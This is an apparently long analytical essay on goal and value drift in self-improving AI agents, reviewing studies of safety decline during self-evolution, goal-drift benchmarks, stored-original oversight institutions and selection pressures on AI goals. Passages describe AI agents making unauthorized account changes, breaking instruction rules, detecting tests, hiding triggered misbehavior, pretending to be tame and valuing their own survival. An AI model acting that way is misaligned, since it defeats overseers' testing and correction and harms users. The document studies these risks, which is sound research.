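Chen and colleagues caution that the harm done by attacks does not show how often self-improvement leads to drift when there is no attacker. Successfully planting a false memory or a malicious tool shows that an agent is vulnerable. To measure drift without an attacker, researchers must let agents evolve on ordinary tasks and compare them with agents that didn't evolve.

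*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) followed an agent through more than 800 harmless web tasks as it stored and reused its experience. The researchers ran a separate safety test at intervals. The rate of unsafe behavior was already about 52% before the agent began to evolve. It rose slightly, to just over 55%, and never returned to its starting level.

*SEABench* (2026) found a larger difference. Evolved agents failed on safety in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%), compared with 833 (24%) for agents that hadn't evolved. The evolved agents also completed more of their tasks (47.2% against 35.7%). An agent that gets further with a task has more opportunities to do something dangerous, so some of the extra failures may come from greater skill rather than weaker restraint.

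The reverse can happen too. *Auditing Self-Evolution in Financial Agents* (2026) tested three systems on banking tasks after they had evolved on harmless ones. One completed 9.6 percentage points more of its tasks but also made unauthorized changes to accounts 10.2 points more often. This held in all three separately evolved lineages. Another system improved even more at its tasks without becoming easier to attack overall. The third had produced something incompatible with the software that ran it, which made the agent look both less capable and safer, because a broken agent rarely completes harmful actions.

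Seemingly harmless self-improvement can therefore make an agent less safe, but doesn't always. The systems differ too much for these studies to support a general rate of drift.

### Goal drift over long tasks

An agent that works for a long time accumulates a record of what it has done, and this record can affect its behavior even if it never edits its code. Arike and colleagues tested this by putting language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The instructions gave each model a goal, such as keeping carbon emissions low, and emails and news stories then pressed it towards a competing goal, such as profit. The drift score compares how the model invests with and without this pressure:

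drift = share invested in line with the goal, without pressure − the same share, with pressure

If a model puts 80% of its money into low-emission companies when left alone and 60% under pressure, its score is 0.2.

When the instructions stated the goal plainly, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.93. They fell sharply when the instructions called the goal the model's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore the other. In a harder test, the model had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this almost perfectly. In 240 runs it never bought the wrong stocks after the switch, even after 64 rounds on the temporary goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds. Models were generally worse at selling the stocks they already held than at choosing new ones.

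Arike and colleagues then tested whether models drift because their instructions are so far back in the text. When they replaced the temporary phase with one meaningless word repeated to the same length, most models drifted much less. When they instead replaced the model's earlier replies with gibberish, drift increased as the gibberish got longer. This suggests that the models copy the pattern of their own past behavior, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

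Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with models from 2025. Apart from GPT-4o mini, which they included for comparison, the models showed essentially no drift over 30 rounds of pressure. The researchers then had the models take over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already moved away from its stated goal, and showed them its past decisions. Several of the models that had resisted the pressure continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the stated goal.

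This experiment comes close to testing succession, since a new agent inherits its predecessor's record along with its instructions. An exact copy of the goal didn't stop the successor from following a bad example. But some models stated the goal correctly and still failed to act on it. In a longer version, they put new money into the right stocks but didn't sell the old ones. Menon and colleagues count this as goal drift because the instructions explicitly covered existing holdings. It looks at least as much like poor execution, and clearer wording alone fixed GPT-5-mini's behavior in one setting.

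Another of their experiments shows that whether an agent kept its goal depends on whose goal researchers measure. They had a model pursue profit for 15 rounds, then rewrote its instructions to favor low emissions while leaving its record in place. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. This was a failure to follow instructions, but it could equally have been a success at keeping the agent's original goal after somebody tried to replace it, or just more copying of past behavior.

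Instructions also compete with values that a model acquired in training. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents a rule and a series of 12 programming requests. In one case, the rule was to save time by not rechecking a user's login before sensitive operations, while comments in the code gave arguments for better security. By the ninth request, GPT-5 mini was breaking the rule in every run. When the rule favored security and the comments gave arguments for speed, it rarely broke the rule.

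In that case GPT-5 mini drifted from its instructions towards a value that its developers presumably wanted it to have. If its final goals include security, they may not have changed. Saebo and colleagues also used a second model to check whether each violation was deliberate. The results supported the view that GPT-5 mini had planned to break the login rule. But in some runs without pressure, the check found no sign of a plan behind the violations, which suggests that the agents had simply failed to follow the rule.

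Arike and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover only goals given in a prompt, not goals acquired in training. An agent that drifts from its prompt may still have the same trained goals, just as an employee who gradually stops following a memo may still have the same values. The tests are good evidence about whether agents stay on task but much weaker evidence about whether their final goals last.

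### Value statements restored at every iteration

If an agent's record can override its instructions, designers can clear the record and restore the instructions. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) did this with an agent based on Claude Opus 5. In each run, the agent spent 15 sessions improving a program for a task such as packing circles into a square or playing the game 2048. Before every session, the control program restored a short statement of values and a set of safety rules to their original wording. The agent kept only the code and notes it had saved from earlier sessions.

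The researchers took four sets of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of what people care about. For example, they told agents given "openness" to prefer bold changes, and agents given its opposite, "conservation", to prefer caution. Some agents had no value statement, and others had irrelevant text of similar length. The researchers ran each version ten times on each of six tasks.

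Liang and colleagues compared versions using Cliff's delta, the chance that a run of one version beats a run of the other minus the chance that it loses. Across all the tasks, openness scored +0.38 against no values and conservation scored −0.27, while the irrelevant text made almost no difference. Openness scored +0.58 against conservation, so it won about 79% of the comparisons if there were no ties. On one programming contest problem the score was +1, meaning every openness run beat every conservation run. The agents also wrote different kinds of program under different values.

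A short text can therefore keep shaping an agent's choices through many rounds of self-improvement while the code the agent produces changes completely, which is roughly what the claim requires. But a program outside the agent kept the text intact, and Liang and colleagues measured what the agents built, not whether their values drifted. An agent could read the same words in every session and interpret them differently as its code and notes accumulated.

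The researchers also let the agents revise their own value statements. The versions that had done best then did worse, and those that had done worst improved. The agents may have rewritten all the statements towards what the underlying model already preferred. The scores alone can't confirm this, but they show that the original differences in performance depended partly on the agents being unable to change the statements.

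### The trilemma of isolated self-evolution

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, argue that some drift is unavoidable. Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post and reply to each other. Their claim is that a society of AI agents cannot have all three of the following:

- Continuous self-evolution: the agents keep learning from their interactions.
- Complete isolation: they receive no data or correction from people.
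- Unchanging safety: they stay as well aligned with human values as they were at the start.

The argument represents human standards of safety as an ideal probability distribution over all possible texts, π*, which gives nearly all its probability to a set of safe texts. Θ_t is the state of all the agents after *t* rounds of learning. In each round, the agents generate text, select some of it, and train only on the selection. Because no outside information enters, any information the agents have about π* must come from their previous state.

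Information theory measures this knowledge by mutual information, *I*, which is how much one thing reveals about another. A theorem called the data processing inequality states that processing a message can't add information about its source. It follows that

I(π*; Θ_(t+1)) ≤ I(π*; Θ_t)

The agents can lose information about human values from one round to the next, but they can never regain it.

Wang and colleagues then explain how the loss might happen. Suppose the agents have a safe habit that appears in one text out of 1,000, such as warning people about a rare drug interaction. If they train on 1,000 texts per round, the chance that none of them contains the warning is

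(1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 0.37

The argument assumes that if neither the habit nor anything similar appears in the training data, the habit's probability tends to fall by at least some fixed fraction. This makes the habit even less likely to appear in the next round. Once it is down to one text in 2,000, it has a 61% chance of being absent. The lost probability may go to unsafe texts or to other safe texts, and in the second case the agents are left with a narrower range of safe behavior. Wang and colleagues count both as a loss of safety, because both move the agents away from π*.

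This is a plausible way for safety to decay, but it doesn't prove decay is inevitable. The inequality allows the information to stay the same forever. The account of the rare habit starts with agents that already show the habit very rarely, and it assumes that a habit fades without practice. Losing information about human values also doesn't always make behavior worse. Agents that answered everything with the same harmless sentence would be useless, but they would be unlikely to be dangerous.

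The experiments fit the theory but are not conclusive. Wang and colleagues ran two isolated systems based on a small model, Qwen3-8B, for 20 rounds. One updated its weights through reinforcement learning and the other stored summaries in memory. Both became easier to trick into giving harmful answers and less accurate on a test of truthfulness. In the reinforcement learning system, the average harmfulness of answers to attacks rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. The experiment had no matching system that received outside correction, so it can't show how much of the decline was due to isolation.

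The examples from Moltbook are weaker evidence. In one, an agent invented a religion called Crustafarianism and others wrote scripture for it. Wang and colleagues describe this as a shared hallucination, but it could just as well be role-playing. Their theory is also about models that retrain on their own output, but a post on Moltbook changes only what other agents read.

### Whether a protected copy escapes

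Suppose the agents store a copy of their original model, *C*, where no later round of learning can alter it. The whole system now consists of the current agents and the copy, and

I(π*; Θ_t, C) ≥ I(π*; C)

The system always has at least as much information about human values as the copy holds, however badly the current agents drift. It also remains isolated by Wang and colleagues' definition, because the copy contains only what was there at the start.

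The system could have the copy write some of the training data in every round, including plenty of examples of rare safe habits. Those habits would then stay in the data, so the assumption that they fade would not apply. Wang and colleagues propose something similar themselves. At set intervals, the system would compare the current agents with the original model and partly reset them if they had moved too far. It could also return to the last version that had passed a safety check.

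The trilemma's argument covers systems that overwrite their only record of their values, so it doesn't apply to a system that keeps a protected copy. However, each reset discards some of what the agents have learned. If the comparison measures only distance from the original, it will penalize useful new skills as well as harmful changes.

The copy can't supply knowledge that the original model lacked. If the original had no settled answer to whether an uploaded mind is a person, the copy won't have one either. It will also preserve any mistakes the designers made.

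### When the judge changes too

Comparing the agents with a copy requires a way to judge whether a difference matters. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a benchmark that stays the same throughout a run. In other systems, the method of judging can change. Some training methods have a model grade its own answers and learn from the grades, and Chen and colleagues describe the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which the standard of success can develop along with the agent.

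Gong and colleagues distinguish evaluator drift, a change in the criteria for judging updates, from selection distortion, which even a fixed judge can cause if it is biased. They warn that if a system revises its judge using outputs the judge has already approved, each round may reinforce the judge's blind spots.

Suppose the paperclip machine employs an automatic inspector that accepts a batch of clips if the wire is within 5% of the thickness of the last accepted batch. To save steel, the machine tries wire that is 4% thinner. The inspector accepts it and adopts the new batch as its standard. After ten rounds of this, the wire is

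1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 34%

thinner than it was at the start, and the clips no longer hold paper. Every batch passed, and at no point did anyone decide to lower the standard. The machine's written goal is still "make paperclips", but its inspector now defines what a paperclip is.

An inspector that always compared new clips with the first batch would have stopped this in the second round, when the wire was almost 8% thinner than the original. But it would still check only thickness, so if the machine switched to a cheaper steel that snapped when bent, the inspector would accept every clip.

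## An institution of AI systems checked against a stored original

*AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, proposes that an institution keep a complete copy of an AI system its founders trusted at the start. The copy could judge almost anything, unlike an inspector that compares every batch of paperclips with the first but checks only the thickness of the wire. Many other AI systems would do the institution's daily work. Some of them might drift as they learned, but the institution would keep its goal if it could detect and correct the drift.

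The proposal assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. It doesn't need superintelligence. The institution's goal could be to keep decisions democratic, to honor a particular religion or to enforce a ban on certain weapons.

### Why learning might shift values

Human goals change with hunger, age, social pressure and new arguments. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that people evolved this way because people don't deliberately try to have as many descendants as possible. They pursue other things that tended to go along with having descendants, and which of these are most useful differs between a starving child and a well-fed grandparent. An AI might lack this reason to change. If it already aims at almost exactly what its training rewards, training would put little pressure on that aim to change.

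An AI that helps run an institution has to keep learning. Unless its values can be separated from what it learns, learning may change them or the concepts that define them. Finnveden and colleagues think such drift could be extremely rare, but they wanted a design that would work even if it wasn't.

### A decision about a new weapon

Suppose the founders set up an institution to ban weapons of mass destruction. Three centuries later, a company builds a swarm of drones the size of bees, each carrying an explosive that can kill one person. Its factory makes a million a week. The founders' list of banned weapons covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, so it doesn't include the drones.

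An inspection system finds them first. Inspecting factories takes little background knowledge, so the institution resets this system every night to a thoroughly tested version. The reset removes any drift from the day before, along with anything useful the system learned. The system aims to do whatever the founders' judges would recommend, so it asks them about cases it doesn't recognize.

Some work needs more experience than a nightly reset allows. A specialist system that has studied the drones for four years is the best informed, but it has also had the most time to drift. It recommends a license on the grounds that each drone is no deadlier than a bullet. A supervisor, which is a copy of the same system that has spent only a few hours on the subject, then reads the recommendation. The supervisor can't check every detail, but it can see that a mistake might kill a million people, so it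 blocks the license until the judges have ruled.

The institution now starts up eleven copies of the original judge. They haven't seen the last 300 years, so they have had no chance to drift, but they also don't know what a drone swarm is. Each copy gets a different briefing, with some reading the company's case first and others the casualty estimates, and the copies can advise on what to tell each other. Eleven judges can't vote on every conceivable response, so a few of them draft plans, and a plan goes ahead only if a majority considers it safe. The judges ban the swarms and order the institution to develop radar and nets to stop any that a smuggler might build.

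The institution has responded to a new threat with new methods, which it chose to serve its original goal. If the judges had made a mistake, the next question would still go to fresh copies of the same original. The paperclip inspector, by contrast, went wrong because each approval changed the standard for the next one.

The stored judge has to survive for this to work. In the online discussion of *AGI and Lock-in*, a participant named Trammell asked how much extra storage would protect a petabyte (a million gigabytes) for a billion years. Finnveden estimated that 25 times the space would be enough, with five copies of every bit at each of five sites and regular repairs. Trammell wondered whether this would disadvantage a civilization against its rivals. Finnveden replied that it would take few resources if the institution protected only a few crucial files, such as the minds of its main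 decision-makers.

The inspector could instead have its own understanding of the ban. For a complicated goal, Finnveden and colleagues lean towards leaving the interpretation to a central group of judges. Supervisors can then check whether a system predicts the judges' rulings accurately and wants to follow them, which is easier than checking that it has absorbed the whole goal. Central rulings also keep systems in different places from fighting over slightly different versions of the ban. But anyone who corrupts the central judges corrupts the whole institution, so several sources should interpret the ban and settle their disagreements before anyone acts.

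### What a vote can fix

Suppose each of the eleven judges has a 5% chance of being wrong, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong only if at least six of them are. The chance of exactly six errors is

462 × 0.05⁶ × 0.95⁵ ≈ 5.6 in a million

where 462 is the number of ways to choose six judges from eleven. Adding the chances of seven or more errors brings the total to about 5.8 in a million. An institution that held one such vote a day would expect a wrong ruling about once every 470 years.

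If a shared cause always misleads all eleven judges together, the vote is always unanimous and the chance of error goes back up to 5%. Copies of one mind are especially likely to share causes of error. Giving the copies different briefings helps with errors that come from the briefing, but it can't remove a flaw in the mind they share.

Even a small shared flaw can invalidate the calculation. If a flaw misleads all the judges on the same 1% of questions, and each judge errs independently on 4% of the rest, each judge is still wrong about 5% of the time.

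| Number of judges | Wrong rulings if all errors are independent | Wrong rulings with the shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 11 | 6 in a million | 1% |
| 21 | 1 in a billion | 1% |

If their errors were fully independent, 21 judges voting every day for a million years would probably never make a wrong ruling. The shared flaw would cause one every few months, and adding more judges wouldn't help.

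### Telling drift from learning

The specialist might favor the drones because it has drifted or because it knows more. Each of Finnveden and colleagues' three signs of drift suggests a way to check which.

The most obvious sign is a conflict with a value the founders stated clearly. Suppose the charter bars everyone, including the institution, from owning a weapon able to kill a million people in a day. If the specialist recommends that the institution build a huge swarm to deter smugglers, any sensible reader can see the conflict. A recommendation to license 500 drones to a police force may be wrong, but it doesn't contradict the charter.

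The next sign is a confident objection from a less-informed version that hears a faithful summary of what the specialist wants. The institution could assign a limited AI to search for summaries that provoke such objections. "The specialist would let a company make enough drones to kill a city, because each one kills only one person" would probably alarm the original judge. But so might "the specialist would release ten million flying robots carrying poison", even if the robots kill only mosquitoes. Finnveden and colleagues note that omitting a crucial fact can make most good decisions sound terrible. The institution therefore needs either a strict definition of "faithful" or judges that object only when they are very sure, though such judges would also miss some real drift.

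The last sign is a conclusion that depends on something the system considers irrelevant. Suppose six judges read the company's case first and five of them approve the drones, while all five judges who read the casualty estimates first reject them. The judges reject the drones by six votes to five, but they would probably have approved them if everyone had read the company's case first. The judges agree that the order shouldn't matter, so the institution has reason to distrust the result, though the ban may just have been too vague to settle the case. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a cautious institution could then choose an option that is certainly not catastrophic, such as locking the drones away. It could also build simple filters to keep its other systems from encountering the argument that caused the trouble.

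### Testing for loyalty

Supervisors could also put the specialist through simulated crises to see whether it stays loyal. Language models can already detect some tests, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Finnveden and colleagues answer that testers at least as capable as the system can spot and remove any clue that would give the test away. This is reasonable, but the system can still detect the test if the testers miss a single clue.

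Testers also can't produce every input. A system could plan to misbehave only when someone shows it the two prime factors of a certain 617-digit number. The testers can't find the factors, but the system could recognize them by multiplying them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest watching a system closely whenever such an unprecedented input appears, and reading its internal computations for plans of this kind. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for it could eventually build AGI transparent enough for this.

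A dangerous argument may change the testers' values too. If even a few testers remain unaffected, they can raise the alarm and have the institution reset everyone who was exposed.

### Objections and replies

The original judge has to learn a great deal before it can rule on drones, and the design was meant to guard against learning. Finnveden and colleagues accept this. They reply that the judge learns only what the case requires, whereas the specialist has taken in four years of other experience. They add that differently briefed copies can reveal much of the remaining arbitrariness. The protection weakens as the world changes, because an older judge needs a longer briefing.

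Wei Dai raised a harder problem in the discussion of *AGI and Lock-in*. In the example, a civilization has fixed its goal as creating as much pleasure as possible. An AI finds an argument for a new design of matter that seems to produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources, but the design actually produces something else. The argument is convincing because of a flaw in reasoning that all the civilization's AIs share. Fresh copies of the original would also be convinced, so a vote can't correct the error.

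Finnveden broadly agreed, and suggested repeating the reasoning under many different conditions and having a wide range of people and AIs review it. Finnveden guessed that a competent, open-minded civilization with plenty of time would usually get such questions right. That may be true, but it depends on having diverse reasoners, which an institution run by copies of one mind would lack.

An institution could avoid dangerous arguments by halting philosophy. Even incoherent values might then last, because nobody would be allowed to discover the incoherence. When Dai asked how anyone could enforce this, Finnveden answered that most AIs could stick narrowly to their jobs, with a few working on technology and none on anything resembling ethics, but added that this seemed like a bad idea. Dai doubted that philosophy and technology can be separated so cleanly, since using a new technology safely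 often raises philosophical questions. With the drones, for example, someone has to decide whether a million small weapons amount to one large one. An even more cautious institution could also halt technological development, but if it did so too early, it could never leave Earth before the Sun made the planet uninhabitable.

Dai also argued that whether a civilization can keep its values fixed matters less than how much it would lose by doing so, for example if the only way to do it would waste 99% of what the future could be worth.

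The same safeguards block changes that the founders might have welcomed. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, describes an AGI that enforces a constitution and is periodically checked against its stored original. The essay compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the US Constitution means. The constitution they helped write protected slavery. Checking against their opinions of 1787 might have kept that protection in place, but checking against the whole document, including its amendment procedure, would have let later generations abolish slavery. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can suppress moral reflection as easily as they suppress corruption. Founders who want to allow reflection have to build it into the goal.

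Resetting minds may also wrong them. The institution starts up eleven judges, briefs them and shuts them down, and it puts other systems through staged crises that they may believe are real. Finnveden and colleagues write that some of these practices would be seriously unethical if the minds were human, and that AI systems may matter morally too. They suggest that designers might be able to create minds that such treatment doesn't harm. They don't pursue the question further, partly because they also want to know what unscrupulous founders could do.

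### Feasibility, likelihood and dominance

*AGI and Lock-in* is about whether such an institution is technically feasible, and mostly leaves aside whether anyone will build one. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate practically all the internal drift it wanted to, though they have no argument that rules out every source of drift. They are most confident about a civilization that stays on Earth for millions of years, because it could simply stagnate. Michael Plant thought this confidence was in tension with the common fear that nobody will manage to align AI. Finnveden replied that people with that fear mostly agree alignment is solvable with enough time, but doubt there will be enough.

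Forethought's essay goes further and calls lasting effects of this kind reasonably likely this century. One reason is that an institution doesn't need to be permanent from the start. A government that can secure its power for ten years may use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. If every step has a 5% chance of failing, only about 60% of such governments would get through ten steps. To last indefinitely, a government has to keep lowering that risk. If it halves the risk at each step, its total chance of ever failing stays below 10%.

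Researchers disagree about whether early commitments are desirable or needed. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes delay as the widely held view, but argues that some good deals are possible only while the parties share the same uncertainty. For example, two countries might agree to share the benefits of AGI while neither knows which will build it first. In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that writers who worry about permanent mistakes underestimate how well markets and democracy have steered societies past predicted crises. On their view, a society may not need a stored original to stay on course.

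Finnveden and colleagues also assume that the institution starts out with uncontested military and economic power. It could then produce far more loyal AI systems than anyone else has, and watch everyone closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival power or settling space beyond its reach. Without rivals, the institution also has time for its safeguards. It can wait for eleven judges to finish their reading, and can use AI that is slower but easier to check. Its dominance still might not last forever. The economist Robin Hanson argued in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that a power that ruled Earth would still face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years.

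Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes one way such dominance could arise. If AI progress sped up enough, the first project to build AGI might gain so large a lead that it became a world government in practice. The note argues that this possibility strengthens the case for a coalition of democracies running the project under temporary rules, though it doesn't claim this would be best all things considered. For example, the members could agree to renegotiate the rules after a set number of years, which would leave time to think before anyone chose an original to store.

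Countries might also fix some goals without one country dominating the others. In Forethought's proposal, two countries would agree on a treaty and train an AGI to enforce it. Each country would have to verify that all of the other's military and police AI was loyal to the treaty, which would require a much better understanding of what an AI's weights contain.

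## Competing AI systems, some with fixed goals and some without

An institution that already dominates the world has time to check its AI systems against a stored original, but most agents would have rivals. In *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, Berglas imagines several superintelligent paperclip makers, one of which loses its goal through a random event or a programming error. The one without the goal eventually replaces the others, like the miscopied machine that put all its wire into copies of itself. Berglas compares giving an AI a goal to balancing a pencil on its point. A skilful person can keep the pencil up for a long time, but once it falls it won't get back up by itself.

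Berglas concludes that every agent's only ultimate goal is to exist. Several commenters thought this claim was too strong. One pointed out that engineers can build an AI to do a single task and then shut down. Another accepted that selection might favor survival in the long run, but denied that this makes survival the goal of every agent now.

Existing is also a vaguer goal than it sounds. One commenter noted that people who want to survive may raise children, give up sex to earn eternal life, or fill a bunker with guns and food. An AI whose only goal was to exist would have to decide whether an upgraded successor, or the system produced by merging with a rival, still counted as itself.

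The commenters also disagreed about whether drifting values help an agent compete. One thought the advantage almost self-evident, since an agent could make many copies of itself with slightly different values and the fittest would spread. One reply was that a paperclip maximizer can treat survival as a means to making more clips. A critic then asked how such a machine, which has to divide its resources between growing and making clips, could keep up with a rival that only has to grow.

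### The growth arithmetic

Suppose each machine can grow by 10% per period if it reinvests everything. The rival does so, but the paperclip machine uses some of its resources to make clips and grows by 9%. If they start at the same size, after *n* periods the rival is (1.10/1.09)ⁿ times as large as the paperclip machine.

| Periods | Size of the rival relative to the paperclip machine |
|---|---|
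| 10 | 1.1 times |
| 100 | 2.5 times |
| 500 | 96 times |
| 1,000 | 9,250 times |

A head start only delays this. If the paperclip machine begins with 99% of all resources and the rival with 1%, the rival catches up after about 500 periods. An initial lead ten times larger would add only another 250 periods.

But a machine whose goal is to make as many clips as possible has no reason to make them early. Suppose it starts with 100 units of resources, which grow 10% per period before any spending on clips, and it can turn each unit into one clip or reinvest it. If it spends 1% of its resources on clips each period and converts the rest after 100 periods, it makes about 614,000 clips. If it makes none until the end, it makes about 1.38 million. By waiting, it also grows as fast as its rival throughout.

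This depends on the machine discounting future clips very little. With a discount factor of γ, reinvesting one unit for a period is worth 1.1 × γ clips, which is more than the one clip it could make now only if γ is above about 0.91. With the chess agent's γ of 0.9, the machine would turn everything into clips immediately and have nothing left to compete with. A risk of loss can have the same effect. If the machine has a 10% chance of losing everything in each period, reinvesting a unit yields an average of 0.99 clips, so even a machine that didn't discount the future at all would turn the unit into a clip immediately.

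Rival AIs can also value the present more than the future. A commenter on Berglas's post compared a paperclip machine that values one clip today as much as two in 100 years with a power-seeking AI that values a 25% chance of ultimate power today as much as a 50% chance tomorrow. The commenter expected the paperclip machine to win. But if one AI had a head start, it would try to stop the other from arising.

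As long as the competition continues, a machine willing to postpone making paperclips has a reason to wait one more period. If the competition never ends, the machine may keep its goal forever without making a single paperclip, and an onlooker couldn't distinguish it from a machine whose only goal is to grow.

### Copying a rival's strategy

Paul Christiano generalized the paperclip machine's defense as the strategy-stealing assumption. The name comes from a proof that the second player can't have a winning strategy in certain symmetrical games where an extra move never hurts. If the second player had one, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy.

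Christiano's version is about flexible influence, meaning resources and power that their owner can later use for almost any purpose. A group can copy whatever an equally powerful AI with strange goals does to gain such influence, even if the group's own goals are different. Suppose a paperclip machine controls 1% of the world's resources, and people with loyal AI systems control the other 99%. The people could split into 99 groups, each with 1% of the resources, and each group could copy the machine's strategy. By symmetry, each group should expect to end up with as much influence as the machine, so people would keep about 99%. They might do even better by working together to stop the machine.

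Christiano considered this a useful approximation and listed many ways it could fail. One is impatience. If the machine starts with 1% of the resources and invests everything, while people invest only a tenth of theirs, the machine accounts for about 9% of the total investment.

Other goals put an AI at a disadvantage because it has to pursue them while it competes. An AI that protects people has to keep them alive throughout the competition. An agent whose goal rules out lying or cruelty has to avoid both at every step. The paperclip machine is therefore an unusually easy case, because it can put off making paperclips until its rivals are gone.

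Some advantages are also open only to agents with certain values. Suppose a dangerous type of reactor lets its owner grow by 12% per period instead of 10%, but has a one-in-a-thousand chance in each period of killing everyone nearby. After 100 periods, an AI that builds it would be about six times as large as one that doesn't, with about a 10% chance of having caused the disaster. An AI that only values making paperclips would accept that risk if its factories would survive. An AI that protects people can't copy the strategy without risking the people it is protecting. The paperclip AI could also threaten to release a plague, and the other AI would have no equivalent threat.

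Even a paperclip machine that is willing to delay making clips can't copy every strategy its rivals use. A rival whose only goal is to spread may burn almost all the metal it finds as fuel to reach the next deposit slightly sooner. The paperclip machine needs that metal for clips, so it might have to choose between falling behind and burning most of the metal it is competing for.

### Whether a fixed goal slows an agent down

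In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) applied a similar worry to human life. People spend time on art, friendship and play partly for their own sake. If these activities stopped helping anyone compete, minds that gave them up could displace those that didn't. Evolution might then keep producing complex, intelligent organizations after eliminating everything people care about. Bostrom argued that under some conditions the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changed which kinds of mind do well.

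*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) argues that even a paperclip machine that postponed making clips would have to work out again what counts as a paperclip whenever its understanding of the world changed. A rival that valued power or intelligence for its own sake might avoid this work and win a close race. The essay predicts that the winners would care less about things like paperclips and more about becoming more intelligent, but not that they would be kind to people.

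The size of this disadvantage depends on whether the upkeep grows with the machine. Suppose the machine starts with 100 units of resources, grows by 10% per period, and uses one unit per period to keep its concept of a paperclip up to date. If the upkeep stays at one unit, the machine's size levels off at 90% of its rival's. If the upkeep is always 1% of the machine's resources, the machine grows by only 9% per period and keeps falling further behind.

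The extra work of keeping a goal fixed seems more likely to be a fixed amount, because a paperclip-making machine can redefine "paperclip" once and send the definition to all its parts. A rival that seeks power and intelligence would have similar work to do, since "power" and "intelligence" also need definitions that still apply after new discoveries.

The essay considers the objection that a paperclip machine can pursue science and computing power as means to its goal, but argues that this doesn't settle which kinds of motivation would last under selection. It bases this partly on people, whose urge to explore the next valley grew into an urge to map the cosmos. But people have never been able to lock their goals in place, so their history is weak evidence about machines that can. One reader worried instead that an AI able to reflect on itself would come to value its own survival above ours.

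### Selection for selfish behavior

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that competition between companies and between countries will favor selfish AI systems. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: variation, inheritance, and differences in how fast variants spread. These conditions resemble Yudkowsky's.

AI systems can easily meet all three conditions for evolution by natural selection. Companies adapt them to different jobs, developers reuse earlier code and training data, and competitors imitate whatever sells. Error-correcting codes wouldn't stop this kind of evolution, because developers change the designs on purpose and one generation can resemble the last without being an exact copy.

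Hendrycks defines selfishness by what an agent does rather than by what it intends. A male lion that kills another male's cubs spreads its own genes without planning to. Similarly, an AI behaves selfishly if it spreads its own information at the expense of others.

Suppose one company tells its AI agents never to break the law, and another tells its agents never to get caught breaking it. Most of the time the agents behave alike. But when breaking the law would be profitable and hard to detect, only the second company's agents are free to do it. If they earn more as a result, other companies will copy them. Agents that break the law may then become common across the industry, even if every agent keeps the goal its developer gave it.

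Hendrycks doesn't think it is enough for some developers to build altruistic AI, because others will build less altruistic systems that outcompete it. Possible remedies include designing better motivations for AI agents, restricting what they can do and creating institutions that reward cooperation.

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that these conditions predict selfishness. Dog breeding also meets them, but its outcome depends on what the breeders want. Breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient by choosing which ones reproduce, and a dog that attacks people may leave no offspring.

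On this view, an animal is domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated because most of them choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich considered AI systems domesticated because people decided which ones to develop and release. GPT-5, for example, did not emerge from varied copies of GPT-4 competing in the wild. Developers also make large, planned changes and borrow ideas from one another, so AI development is less like evolution through small, random mutations.

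Domesticated AI systems aren't necessarily safe. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill. Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks about what could happen if AI systems "go feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for money and computing time. They add that even then the AI systems might plan their own evolution, choosing new features instead of leaving everything to blind selection.

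An AI might also pretend to be tame so that its developers keep it. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI with this plan is already selfish, so the plan can't explain how selection made it selfish. For selection to produce selfishness, the trait would have to build up over many generations without the developers noticing and selecting against it. They knew of no compelling reason to expect this.

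### A simulation of breeding by test score

Bad traits could build up unnoticed if developers choose AI systems by a test that measures the wrong thing. Eicher (2026) explored this with a population of very simple artificial models in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*.

Each model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has two numbers attached. Its alignment signal is how much it helps the model on a test, and its true value is how much good or harm it does in the world. A belief is deceptive if it has a positive signal but a negative value. The two numbers have a correlation ρ, which is 1 if the test tracks true value perfectly and 0 if it doesn't track it at all. In the simplest version, the expected share of deceptive beliefs before selection is

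1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/(2π)

This is 25% if ρ is 0, about 17% if ρ is 0.5, and still about 10% if ρ is 0.8.

The models take the test, and those with higher scores are more likely to become parents of the next generation. A model's chance of being chosen is proportional to e^(βF), where *F* is its test score and β sets the strength of selection. If β is 15, a model that scores 0.1 higher than another is about 4.5 times as likely to be chosen. Each child inherits its parent's beliefs, and in some versions mutation replaces a few of them at random.

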